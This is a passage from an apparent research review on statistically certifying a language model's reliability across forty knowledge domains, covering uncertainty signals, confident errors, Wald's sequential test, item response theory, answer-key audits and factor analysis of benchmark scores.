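| Infeasible Benchmark | 80.1 | 60.3 | 70.2 | 63.1 |

Entropy had the best average on all three, but 70 percent is not high when a method that treated every question alike could score about 50 percent. Unanswerable questions also differ from the company's problem, which is that a model may not know a fact any pharmacist could look up.

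They then compared the generated questions with KUQ by checking whether the targets expressed uncertainty when they should. The F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms, were close: 0.73 on both sets for the Llama model, 0.51 and 0.48 for ChatGLM3, and 0.43 and 0.45 for ChatGLM2. The generated set therefore gives similar results to a human-made one, but this doesn't show that the targets' confident answers were right.

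In a last comparison, human experts and the agent both steered the targets to low-entropy questions within 50 rounds, though the experts were faster. Random questions from a science book did not have this effect. The comparison shows that the agent learned something, but finding questions a model is sure about is the easier half of finding the boundary of its knowledge.

### Entropy jumps and Fisher information

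Choosing questions by Fisher information requires item parameters. Knowledge Boundary Discovery has none, so its agent has to learn from experience which questions earn a reward.

The two rules also favor different questions. Fisher information is highest for questions with even odds of success, and the agent's reward is highest when the entropy jumps from one extreme to the other. After a question with an entropy of 30, one at 105, in the middle of the gap, gives a reward of 75, while one at 200 gives 170. The reward is the difference between the entropies of answers to two different questions. Wang and Lu call it information gain, but that term means the change in uncertainty about one thing after an observation.

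Under a response model, each answer helps to predict the answers to every other question in the bank, which is why 37 questions could stand in for 2,815 in the medical study. Knowledge Boundary Discovery doesn't assume a common ability, so it can find gaps that no difficulty scale would predict, but its two sets of questions provide little information about a question in neither set. That is a serious limitation for a company with forty domains, unless the company can measure the model's uncertainty on each new question as it arrives.

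### How well uncertainty separates right answers from wrong ones

*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) measured this for three mid-sized open models that reason before answering. The scores were agreement among repeated answers, the confidence the model stated as a number, and the average of the two. The table gives AUROC, which here is the chance that a right answer gets a higher score than a wrong one.

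| Subject | Stated confidence, 1 answer | Agreement, 8 answers | Both, 2 answers | Both, 8 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Engineering | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Chemistry | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Health | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| History | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Law | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.68 |

Combining the two signals from two answers usually works better than eight answers with either signal alone, so this check need not be expensive.

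The gap between engineering and law can greatly change how many answers the company can use. Suppose a model is right 80 percent of the time in both, and the company accepts only answers above a confidence cutoff, set so that 95 percent of the accepted answers are right. If the confidence scores of right and wrong answers follow two normal curves of equal width, the company could accept about 60 percent of the engineering answers but only about 4 percent of the legal ones.

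Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, tested stated confidence in 33 models from eight families, with 250 MMLU questions in each of six subject groups. The average AUROC ranged from 0.66 for formal reasoning to 0.75 for applied and professional subjects. Formal subjects came last here although mathematics did well in the other study, perhaps because these models were not told to reason step by step. The results for a single model in a single subject group are unreliable, since half of them rest on 20 errors or fewer. When Cacioli split the questions into random halves, a model's profile in one half correlated at only 0.16 with its profile in the other.

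Confidence with a good AUROC also may not be able to pick the best of several answers to one question. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) gives an example with two questions and ten answers to each. For the first question, nine answers are right and all ten get a confidence score of 1. For the second, one answer is right and all ten get a score of 0. The AUROC is 0.9 overall but 0.5, the level of chance, within each question. These scores are still good enough for drawing a boundary between questions.

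### Confident errors

The main objection to using agreement is the isoniazid problem, that a model can give the same wrong answer every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) counts an error as self-consistent if the model's standard answer is wrong and 15 random samples all mean the same as that answer. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. Semantic entropy detected inconsistent errors well, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, but on self-consistent errors its AUROCs were 0.36 to 0.54, about as good as guessing or worse.

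How common such errors are depends partly on the sampling settings. Tan and colleagues sampled with fairly little randomness, and *HACK* (2025) found more confident errors in Mistral models at that setting than with more randomness. But these errors can be very common on hard questions. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, reports a study that took 50 samples per question on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Agreement was above 80 percent in 77 percent of cases, and 48 percent of those answers were wrong, so more than a third of all cases were confident errors.

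Reasoning seems to make wrong answers harder to catch by comparing repeated answers. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, keeping everything else about each model the same. With reasoning on, the chance that two wrong answers to the same question matched rose in all ten comparisons. For the smaller model on GPQA Diamond, it rose from 65 to 77 percent. But reasoning also prevented many errors. On average, the share of problems that the models got right less than half the time fell from 37 to 14 percent.

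A second model can catch some of these errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues also trained small classifiers to detect errors from a model's internal activations. On self-consistent errors, the classifiers reached AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 with that model's activations alone, and 0.81 to 0.93 when they also used the activations of a second model reading the answer. However, different models' errors are not fully independent, since Ding found that confident errors recurred across companies' models more often than chance would explain.

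### Correcting for confident errors in each domain

People who judge questions separately can reply that testing each domain would show how often the model is confidently wrong there. Suppose the company has 400 pharmacology questions with known answers, and the model gets 340 right, or 85 percent, which is below the threshold. On 300 of those questions, at least nine of the model's ten answers agree, and it gets 288 of these right, or 96 percent. The company could use the model's answers in those cases and send the remaining quarter of questions to a pharmacist.

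A cutoff on agreement is better than a single verdict because some answers can still be trusted in a domain that fails as a whole. It can't identify the 12 confident errors, though, and if more than 5 percent of a domain's unanimous answers were wrong, no cutoff would be strict enough. The estimate is also rough, since with 12 errors in 300, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 6 percent.

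The correction has to come from the same domain and the same model. Gemini 2.5 Pro's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71 across all of Cacioli's questions, but 0.89 on applied subjects and 0.49 on natural science, no better than chance. Althoubi combined six signals into one confidence score and tuned it on Gemma models. On Olmo models, the score still ranked answers fairly well, but its average gap between predicted and actual accuracy was 34 points, compared with 10 for a score tuned on Olmo. A cutoff that makes one model safe in pharmacology may therefore be far too low for its replacement.

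## How many questions it takes to establish a reliability threshold

All four approaches need some questions with known answers, if only to set a cutoff, and a company with forty domains needs a set for each one. Adaptive tests can estimate a model's ability with few questions, and the medical study used only 37 per model. Showing that a model is right 95 percent of the time is a different task, and the best questions for estimating ability give little direct evidence of it.

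### From an ability to a forecast

Suppose every question that users ask in a domain has difficulty 0 and discrimination 1. Under the two-parameter model, a language model needs an ability of ln 19, or about 2.94, to answer 95 percent of them correctly. An adaptive test would mostly give this language model questions with difficulty near 2.94, and the tester would then use the two-parameter formula to predict its success on the easier questions that users ask.

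After 36 well-matched items, the standard error is 0.316, counting the prior. If the estimated ability is 2.94, a 95 percent success rate, two standard errors either side gives a range from 2.31 to 3.58, or 91 to 97 percent. To be confident that a model is above 95 percent, the company would need an estimate of about 3.58, or 97 percent.

A random sample reaches similar precision without a response model, but needs more questions. For a margin of 3 points at 95 percent accuracy, the number of questions n has to satisfy

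1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 / n) = 0.03

so n is about 203. The adaptive test therefore needs roughly a fifth as many questions, and the whole saving depends on the curve being right between the hard questions in the test and the easy ones that users ask. If the easy questions have a discrimination of 0.8 instead of 1, a model with an ability of 2.94 gets 91 percent of them right. Nothing in the answers to the hard questions would reveal this.

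### Wald's sequential test

The company wants a pass or a fail, though, and may not need a precise estimate to get one. The statistician Abraham Wald devised a test for such decisions during the Second World War. He named it the sequential probability ratio test in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

The tester picks a success rate that should pass and one that should fail, say 95 and 85 percent. The tester then tracks the probability of the answers so far if the model is right 95 percent of the time, divided by their probability if it is right 85 percent of the time. This ratio starts at 1. Each right answer multiplies it by 0.95/0.85, or about 1.12, and each wrong answer multiplies it by 0.05/0.15, or one third.

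The model passes if the likelihood ratio climbs to (1 − β)/α and fails if the ratio drops to β/(1 − α), where α is the accepted risk of passing a model that is right 85 percent of the time and β is the accepted risk of failing one that is right 95 percent of the time. With both risks at 5 percent, the limits are 19 and 1/19. A model passes if it gets its first 27 answers right, and fails if it gets three of its first six wrong.

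The average length of the test is easiest to work out in logarithms. A right answer adds 0.111 to the logarithm of the ratio, and a wrong answer subtracts 1.099. A model that is right 95 percent of the time therefore gains, on average,

0.95 × 0.111 − 0.05 × 1.099 = 0.0507 per question

For a model that is right 95 percent of the time, the log-likelihood ratio rises by an average of 0.0507 per question. It finishes at +2.94 in 95 percent of tests and at −2.94 in the rest, which averages 2.65, so the test takes about 52 questions on average (2.65 / 0.0507). For a model that is right 85 percent of the time, the ratio falls by an average of 0.0703 per question, so the test takes about 38. The true averages are several questions higher because the last answer usually moves the ratio past the limit.

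A fixed-length test with the same two error risks would need about 90 questions. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with those risks needs fewer questions on average than the sequential probability ratio test when the model's accuracy equals one of the two chosen rates.

The two risks need not be equal. *ConSol* (2025) uses Wald's test to decide when a model's repeated attempts at a problem are consistent enough. In its example, α is 5 percent and β is 10 percent, which gives limits of 18 and about 0.105. A company that fears false passes more than false failures could set α at 1 percent and β at 10 percent. The test would then take about 75 questions on average for a good model and about 32 for a bad one.

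### What a pass means

Passing this test shows only that a model is probably right more than 85 percent of the time, which is much less than the company wants to know. A model that is right 91 percent of the time passes about half the time, after 71 questions on average. Psychometricians call the range between the two rates, 85 and 95 percent, the indifference region. *Modern Sequential Analysis and its Applications to Computerized Adaptive Testing* (2011) describes it as the range so close to the pass mark that neither verdict would be a serious error. If the company really needs 95 percent, passing a model that is right 88 percent of the time would probably be a serious error, so the region should not include 88 percent.

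Narrowing the region is expensive. The table gives the average number of questions when both risks are 5 percent.

| Should pass | Should fail | Questions if the model should pass | Questions if it should fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 85% | 52 | 38 |
| 95% | 90% | 159 | 128 |
| 95% | 93% | 782 | 704 |
| 98% | 95% | 218 | 163 |

The last row applies the threshold strictly, since a model at or below 95 percent has at most about a 5 percent chance of passing. But a model must then be well above 95 percent to pass reliably.

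Individual tests can also run much longer than average. *Modern Sequential Analysis and its Applications to Computerized Adaptive Testing* describes a truncated version for human examinees, which forces a decision after a set number of items. Ling and colleagues note in their survey that some sequential methods for language models can also escalate a case or abstain. Either option suits the company better than a forced decision, because the company can keep a person in charge of any domain still undecided after, say, 200 questions.

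### The bill for forty domains

| Method | Questions per domain | For forty domains |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive estimate, standard error 0.316 | 36 | 1,440 |
| Random sample, margin of 3 points | 203 | 8,120 |
| Wald's test, 95 against 85 percent | 38 to 52 | 1,510 to 2,090 |
| The same, with a 5 percent risk across all forty verdicts | 95 to 131 | 3,800 to 5,260 |

The last row accounts for errors accumulating across the forty domains. If each verdict has a 5 percent risk of error, the company should expect about two wrong verdicts, and the chance that all forty are right is only 13 percent. Reducing the risk per domain to one fortieth of 5 percent makes the tests about two and a half times as long.

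Wald's test needs only slightly more questions than the adaptive estimate and requires far fewer assumptions. It uses random questions from the domain and a correct answer key, but no item parameters. It seems the best place for the company to start when roughly sorting domains into good and bad.

### Choosing items for the pass mark

Tests for people often combine Wald's method with a response model. A pass-or-fail test can use the items that give the most information at the cut score, the ability that separates a pass from a fail, rather than items near the examinee's estimated ability. An examinee far below the cut score then gets items that are much too hard. The answers don't show exactly how weak the examinee is, but a pass-or-fail decision doesn't require that.

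In the example, success rates of 85 and 95 percent correspond to abilities of 1.73 and 2.94. The best items for separating them have a difficulty halfway between, at 2.34. The weaker model gets 35 percent of these right and the stronger one 65 percent, which widens the gap from 10 points to 30. Each right answer adds 0.605 to the logarithm of the ratio and each wrong answer subtracts the same amount. For either model, the logarithm therefore moves by an average of 0.178 per question, and the test takes about 15 questions. A model with an ability of 0 fails after about six. At 15 questions each, forty domains would take around 600.

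This design needs the fewest questions so far, but it relies most heavily on the response model. The company would trust a language model to be right 95 percent of the time even though it got a third of the test wrong. The company would also need hard questions with reliable parameters. The medical bank has no questions that hard, so it couldn't be used to build this test.

### Borrowing from other domains

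A company can also ask fewer questions by using results from one domain as evidence about another. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) makes this case using 56 MMLU subjects, which have between 91 and 1,534 questions each. Models that do well in one subject usually do well in the others, and the paper argues that scoring each subject separately wastes this information, especially in the smallest subjects.

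The usual technique is partial pooling, which moves each domain's result towards the average, and moves it further when the domain has few questions. Suppose a model's accuracy in other domains averages 95 percent, with a standard deviation of about 3 points. This information carries as much weight as roughly 60 extra questions, 57 of them answered correctly. If the model gets 36 of 40 pharmacology questions right, the pooled estimate is (36 + 57)/(40 + 60), or 93 percent, with a standard error of about 2.5 points, compared with 4.7 from the 40 questions alone.

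But pooling makes it harder for a company to find exceptions. If the model gets only 32 of 40 tax questions right, the tax questions alone suggest an accuracy of 80 percent, but the pooled accuracy is 89 percent because the model did better in pharmacology.

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) takes a more cautious approach, treating domains as independent and sharing information only among subdomains of the same domain. It then weights the subdomains by how often a task draws on each. Results on common drugs could then inform an estimate for rare drug interactions, but not one for tax. Pilditch pools at a still lower level, among the questions within one task, and optstop directs its later questions to where the model's answers vary most. The narrower kinds of pooling seem safer for deciding whether to trust a model in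 a particular domain.

### A ceiling that hard questions don't reveal

The forecast of 95 percent also assumed that the upper asymptote, d, is 1. If d is 0.96 on the questions users ask, the success rate falls to 0.96 × 0.95, or 91 percent.

An adaptive test would almost certainly miss this ceiling. On an item the model would otherwise get right half the time, the ceiling lowers success from 50 to 48 percent. Detecting that 2-point gap at two standard errors takes about 2,500 such questions. Even then, the tester could not distinguish the ceiling from slightly lower ability, because lowering ability by 0.08 has the same effect on these items. The test would lower its ability estimate by 0.08 and predict 94.6 percent accuracy on the easy questions, when the true figure is 91 percent.

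Very easy questions reveal the ceiling much faster. Where the two-parameter curve predicts 99.5 percent accuracy, a model should get about one question in 200 wrong, but with a ceiling of 0.96 it gets about nine wrong. About a hundred such questions would usually be enough to notice the difference, but they rank last by Fisher information.

Estimating the ceiling in advance, during item calibration, needs more data than most studies have. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted item response models with one to four parameters per question to eight safety benchmarks, using about 170 language models per benchmark. The four-parameter version never came out best. On several benchmarks it fitted the data worse than the three-parameter version. Because the three-parameter model is a special case of the four-parameter one, this can only happen if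 the software failed to find the best fit. It had to estimate up to about 5,000 parameters from about 170 sets of answers. The result is a good reason to use the two-parameter model for ranking, but it is not evidence that the ceilings are at 1.

### Wrong answer keys

A low ceiling can come from able models slipping on easy questions or from errors in the answer key, and the company should respond differently to each. If the models are slipping, users will see the same errors. If the key is wrong, the model loses marks for right answers, so a good model may fail.

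In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) looked for bad questions using only models' right and wrong answers. If one ability explains performance, models that get one question right should be more likely to get any other question right. They flagged the 50 questions in each of nine benchmarks that least fitted this pattern and had experts review them. In the benchmark where the method worked best, 84 percent of the flagged questions had real flaws.

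Errors in GSM8K can determine whether a model meets a 95 percent threshold. An earlier revision had marked 88 of the 997 questions as invalid, and the new review found 16 more. A perfect model that was marked wrong on all 88 would score 91 percent. Many faults were in the grading software, not the questions. On one question, the software accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". After the earlier revision, DeepSeek-R1 moved from third-last to second place.

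Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, because similar models tend to make similar mistakes and their answers provide less information about the questions. A company with a new private question bank would have to pay for the models' answers, but it could run the audit once and reuse the corrected answer key.

In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) used the upper asymptote to look for wrong answer keys in seven benchmarks with about 21,000 questions. They estimated the abilities of 114 models from well-behaved questions, then held those abilities fixed and fitted two curves to each question. Stronger models do better on the curve with a ceiling of 1 and worse on the curve with a ceiling of 0. If the second curve fitted better, they treated the key as suspect. Of the 200 most suspicious questions, 95 percent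 had wrong keys.

GPT-5.4 judged whether each answer key was correct by weighing the judgments of several strong models, which makes the 95 percent less reassuring for the company. If strong models all make the same mistake on a question whose key is correct, GPT-5.4 may well call the key wrong. Those shared mistakes are the confident errors that the company most needs to find, so a pharmacist should review the flagged questions before anyone changes or deletes them.

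The method also can't measure a ceiling of 0.96 on a single question, because if 50 of the models are strong enough for the ceiling to matter, we would expect only two of them to fail because of it. Nearly two thirds of the fitted ceilings were above 0.999. The audit is good at finding questions with badly wrong keys. If 4 percent of a bank's keys are wrong, that alone produces an average ceiling of about 0.96.

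Land and Bikel also found that one model trained to score other models' answers agreed with the suspect keys 78 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for similar models. The model may have trained on the benchmark's data, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to this kind of test. A company could keep a few known errors in its question bank to check for these problems.

### Adaptive against random selection

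The calculations above show that adaptive tests have a large advantage when the response model is right. In direct comparisons on real language models, the advantage is smaller and shrinks as tests get longer.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected answers from 192 language models to 5,255 items. On a safety benchmark, a "right" answer may mean refusing a harmful request, answering a harmless one that looks harmful, or avoiding a popular falsehood. In each of 20 trials, they calibrated the items on three quarters of the models and tested the rest. They estimated each model's score on the full benchmark from an adaptive test and from random sets of items of the same size, using the same statistical correction for both.

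With ten items, adaptive tests had 18 to 34 percent less error than random ones on three of the eight benchmarks. With 25 items, the advantage was 4 to 21 percent. By 50 items, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight. Adaptive selection kept its advantage longer on a combined score for all eight benchmarks, where random sets needed about 55 items to match 25 adaptive ones. Beyond 100 items, the two methods differed little on that score.

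Part of the reason is that calibration overestimates discrimination for the items that appear to discriminate best. With fewer than 200 models, some items separate strong from weak models partly by luck, and a selection rule is more likely to pick those items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured this by splitting the models in half, choosing the 25 most discriminating items in one half and checking them in the other. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the items kept only 28 percent of their estimated discrimination. A prior that discouraged extreme values raised this to 68 percent. The study's adaptive tests used the improved estimates, so the comparison already includes this correction.

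A random sample's score also gets steadily closer to the full score as the sample grows, whatever the item parameters are. An adaptive test that relies on a slightly wrong curve keeps some of its error however many items it includes, which probably explains why random selection catches up. This matters for the company because certifying 95 percent takes more than ten questions. Even the better short tests were too imprecise to certify that level. A fixed set of 25 items chosen to measure truthfulness estimated scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, with a typical error of 5.2 points, compared with 6.5 for random items.

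### Scoring forecasts on questions the model has not seen

Most comparisons, including this one, judge a short test by how closely it estimates the score on the full question bank, which includes the questions already asked. Suppose a model is right 90 percent of the time and a tester asks 100 random questions from a bank of 200. The sample score typically differs from the full-bank score by 2.1 points and from the model's true accuracy by 3.0 points. The error against the full bank is smaller only because half the bank's answers are already known.

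Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, avoided this by scoring every forecast on questions the tester had not used. They gave 65 models 109,564 questions from 163 tasks, and in each trial they calibrated on 55 models and tested the other ten. The table gives the average error, in percentage points, of forecasts for 128 unused questions when the tester had asked only questions from the same task. Each method used whichever way of choosing questions worked best for it.

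| Method | 8 questions | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, pulled slightly towards earlier models' average | 10.6 | 8.5 | 6.4 | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| Regression on earlier models | 7.9 | 6.3 | 5.3 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Rasch model | 8.7 | 6.9 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| Two-parameter model, Fisher information | 6.5 | 5.4 | 4.7 | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| Model with several abilities | 6.4 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 3.9 | 3.4 |

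Sixteen well-chosen questions did almost as well as a plain average over 64. With 128 questions, the best methods and the plain average differed by 0.7 points. Some of the remaining error comes from chance variation in the 128 questions used for scoring. For a model that is right 80 percent of the time, that variation alone adds an average error of nearly 3 points to any forecast that ignores question difficulty, so the short tests are somewhat better than the table suggests.

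Krumdick and colleagues focused on forecasting performance on tasks the model had not tried. Their main method describes each model by one general ability and a few narrower ones, then picks the question that most reduces uncertainty about the model's answers on the target tasks. After 16 questions, it predicted accuracy on 112 unseen tasks with an average error below 7 points. After 128 questions, the error was still between 5 and 6 points. A company could use such a forecast to guess which domains are worth testing, but the errors are too large to approve any domain on that basis.

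They also count tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes, because questions differ so much in length. A puzzle about faulty tables used 60 times as many tokens as a question about world religions. When the method divided each question's information by its expected token count, it reached an error of 7 points with 22,000 tokens instead of 141,000. Choosing the questions that used the fewest tokens did not work. The number of questions may therefore be a poor guide to the company's bill, particularly if an adaptive test tends to select hard problems that need long answers.

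The main experiment left out models that reason at length before answering. A small trial with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 16 tasks found no clear loss of accuracy when its reasoning was switched on.

### Accuracy depends on the mix of difficulties

All these counts take for granted that the test questions resemble what users will ask. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, put the problem in mathematical terms. If s(z) is a model's success rate on questions of difficulty z, its score on a benchmark of n questions is

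S = (1/n) × [s(z₁) + s(z₂) + … + s(zₙ)]

The score therefore depends on the model's success curve and on how many questions the benchmark has at each difficulty. The same model can pass or fail depending on the mix. Take a model with an ability of 3 and questions with a discrimination of 1:

| Difficulty | Success rate | Share in the test | Share among users' questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 98% | 60% | 30% |
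| 0 | 95% | 35% | 40% |
| 2 | 73% | 5% | 30% |
| Overall accuracy | | 96% | 89% |

More test questions would only make the company surer of the wrong number.

Sun and colleagues measure the mismatch as the average distance the test questions would have to move along a difficulty scale from 0 to 1 to match the intended mix. They also prove that if the gap between two models changes by at most L per unit of difficulty, a mismatch of W can distort the difference in their scores by at most L × W. The same reasoning applies to one model's score. If success falls steadily from 100 percent on the easiest questions to 50 percent on the hardest, a mismatch of 0.10 can shift the score by up to 5 points, enough to turn 95 percent into 90.

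Of the 25 benchmarks they examined, 10 had a mismatch of at least 0.10. But they compared each benchmark with an even spread of difficulties, which they defend as neutral when the intended use is unknown. A company's users probably ask far more easy questions than hard ones, so the company should estimate the mix of difficulties from their past questions.

Benchmarks can also have gaps, which are ranges of difficulty with no questions. Sun and colleagues prove that if a change in performance falls entirely within a gap, no amount of repeating the test will reveal it. Their program, BenchFill, rewrites existing questions to create new ones at the missing difficulty levels. Adding three questions per benchmark shortened the three largest gaps by a combined 21 to 39 percent.

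The mix of difficulties is also the best reason to estimate a model's ability as well as its overall percentage of correct answers. If 5 percent of questions are hard, a random sample of 203 includes only about ten hard ones. If hard questions then grow to 30 percent of what users ask, the uncertainty from those ten answers alone adds a margin of about 8 percentage points either side of the new estimate.

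## Whether one ability per domain explains a model's answers

A pharmacology test built on a response model summarizes a language model's knowledge of drugs in one number. If one number is enough, answers about blood thinners help predict answers about antibiotics. If it isn't, a model could get a good ability estimate while knowing very little about antibiotics, and the standard error would not reflect that gap.

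The company also needs to know whether its forty domains share an ability. If they do, a model's answers in contract law help estimate its ability in tax accounting, and the company can ask fewer questions in each domain. Researchers have mostly studied this with factor analysis, which psychologists developed to work out how many abilities explain people's test scores.

### How factor analysis works

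Factor analysis starts from correlations. Suppose many models take tests in pharmacology, contract law and tax accounting. Their scores correlate at 0.72 for pharmacology and law, 0.63 for pharmacology and tax, and 0.56 for law and tax. A single hidden ability, or factor, could produce all three correlations if each score depends on it like this:

score = loading × ability + remainder

A domain's loading is the correlation between its score and the factor. The loadings are 0.9 for pharmacology, 0.8 for law and 0.7 for tax. Multiplying any two of them gives the observed correlation between those domains' scores, for example 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for pharmacology and law.

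The square of a test's loading is the share of the differences between models on that test that the factor explains. Here the shares are 81, 64 and 49 percent, so researchers would report their average and say that one factor explains 65 percent of the variance. The other 35 percent comes partly from chance and partly from real knowledge specific to one domain, and the size of each part can't be worked out from the percentage alone.

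With more tests, one factor may not reproduce every correlation. If scores on contract law and property law correlate more strongly than their loadings imply, researchers can add another factor or let the unexplained parts of the two scores correlate. To choose the number of factors, they often use parallel analysis, which keeps only those that explain more variance than their counterparts in random data of the same size.

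### One general factor or several

In the first factor analysis of language models, Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three factors in the results of 29 models on 34 HELM tasks, and named them comprehension, language modeling and reasoning. Kearns (2025) notes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the three-factor model fitted poorly, which is unsurprising with fewer models than tasks. The factors also overlapped, with a correlation of 0.51 between comprehension and reasoning.

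Larger samples mostly point to one broad ability. Ilić and Gignac (2024), whose work Kearns also summarises, tried to sort leaderboard tasks into categories from a theory of human intelligence, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but couldn't get an acceptable fit. They could fit the results of 591 models with a general factor behind every task, plus a smaller factor that combined reading, writing and subject knowledge. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis kept a single factor, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76.

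*Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue, 2026) suggests that one ability may dominate because language models all start by learning to predict Internet text. This explanation is plausible, and if it is right, the general factor should be weaker in domains that the Internet covers badly, which may include some of the company's.

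*Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (Federiakin, 2025) examined two versions of the Hugging Face leaderboard, each with six benchmarks. The table compares its results with the other results and with a study of safety benchmarks. The Federiakin percentages are averages of the squared loadings.

| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained by one factor |
|---|---|---|---|
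| Federiakin, older leaderboard | 3,792 | 6 benchmarks | 77% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | Leaderboard tasks | 66% |
| Federiakin, newer leaderboard | 1,543 | 6 benchmarks | 54 to 59% |
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | 134 | 8 safety benchmarks | 47% |

One factor can explain a high percentage of the variance and still not be enough. On the older leaderboard, it explained 77 percent but failed the usual tests of fit. The correlations it implied were typically off by only about 0.05, but the errors for some pairs of benchmarks were much larger. The parts of the MMLU and GSM8K scores that general ability didn't explain correlated at 0.40, probably because both benchmarks contain mathematics. For HellaSwag and TruthfulQA, the corresponding correlation was −0.56. Federiakin suggests that the vague common sense tested by HellaSwag can conflict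 with the factual accuracy tested by TruthfulQA.

These leftover links are hard to interpret in detail. On the newer leaderboard, Federiakin found different links depending on whether the analysis corrected for guessing. Competition mathematics was linked to MMLU-Pro without the correction, but with it that link disappeared and a new one appeared between MMLU-Pro and the science questions in GPQA. Something besides general ability seems to affect the scores, but it's unclear exactly what.

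The safety benchmarks in the last row of the table divide more clearly. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues first estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, then analysed those abilities. Two factors explained 69 percent of the variance and three explained 77 percent. They chose three:

- Refusal strictness. Models that refused harmful requests on one benchmark usually did so on others, but also tended to refuse harmless requests that looked harmful.
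- Truthfulness, which had almost no correlation with refusal strictness (0.01).
- Contextual harm, which correlated at 0.65 with refusal strictness.

The truthfulness and contextual-harm factors each rest on only two benchmarks, and one version of parallel analysis kept two factors instead of three. The researchers say they can't cleanly decide between the two counts. But a single "safety ability" is clearly inadequate, since a model that refuses everything can gain points on one benchmark and lose them on another. Knowledge rarely involves this trade-off, because learning contract law doesn't usually make a model worse at pharmacology. The 47 percent is therefore probably lower than the company would find across its domains.

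The disagreement over the number of factors is also partly about how to describe the same correlations. One broad factor with several narrow ones can often describe them as well as several overlapping broad factors, so Burnell's three correlated factors and Ilić and Gignac's general factor may not differ much. For the company, it matters more how far a model's ability in one domain can depart from its general level.

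### Domains that are not one ability

Questions grouped under one name may not all measure the same ability. Zan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?*, sorted 37 benchmarks into human categories, such as summarization and examinations. They then regrouped them by how similarly the benchmarks ranked 52 models, all with under 10 billion parameters to limit the influence of size on the rankings.

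The six examination benchmarks, including MMLU, ended up in one group. The three summarization benchmarks ended up in three different groups, perhaps partly because they include both Chinese and English texts. Among the commonsense tests, SIQA's ranking of the models correlated at only 0.20 with HellaSwag's and 0.06 with PIQA's. A single "commonsense" ability score for these models would therefore have averaged results that were barely correlated.

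Within MMLU, model rankings in broad subject areas, such as the humanities and social sciences, were very similar to the overall ranking. Some similarity is expected, because each area's questions also count towards the overall score. Similar rankings are also little help in finding gaps between a model's scores in different subjects. If every model scored ten points lower in law than in biology, the rankings in the two subjects could be identical.

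Haznitrama and colleagues found a possible exception to the general factor. They gave ten models three tests that psychologists use on people, covering abstract patterns, working memory and changing rules. The combined score correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 ordinary benchmarks, but the picture version of the pattern test correlated at only 0.09. With about ten models, the true value of the second correlation could be from roughly −0.6 to 0.7, so this is only weak evidence that the general score can miss a narrow skill.

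### Is the general factor just model size?

Larger models do better at nearly everything, which by itself would make all scores rise together. Kearns argues that the supposed general ability is mostly a stand-in for size. Kearns tested this on 4,395 models from the newer leaderboard, using their scores on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks such as detecting sarcasm and tracking objects as people swap them.

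An ordinary factor analysis with five factors gave one dominant factor, with 72 percent of the variance that the factors explained together. (This is a share of the explained variance only, so it isn't comparable with the percentages in the table.) Kearns then made two changes. One was to relate ability to scores by an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. The other was to treat size as a cause of each ability:

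ability = weight × log(number of parameters) + remainder

The dominant factor disappeared, and three large factors replaced it, explaining 41, 36 and 14 percent of the variance. The largest was strongest in simple counting and parsing tasks, the second in sarcasm and everyday causal reasoning, and the third in tasks with many steps to track. Kearns concludes that the general factor was an artifact of size.

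The thesis's own results don't support that conclusion. With the S-shaped curve but no information about size, the shares were 41, 37 and 14 percent, almost the same as with size included. Changing the curve therefore split up the dominant factor, and adding size did very little.

A simpler check in the thesis also suggests that size explains some, but far from all, of what the tasks have in common. Removing the effect of size from every score reduced the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, and the variance explained by the strongest single component from about 62 to 49 percent. Some of the remaining correlation may come from the amount and quality of training data, which parameter count doesn't measure.

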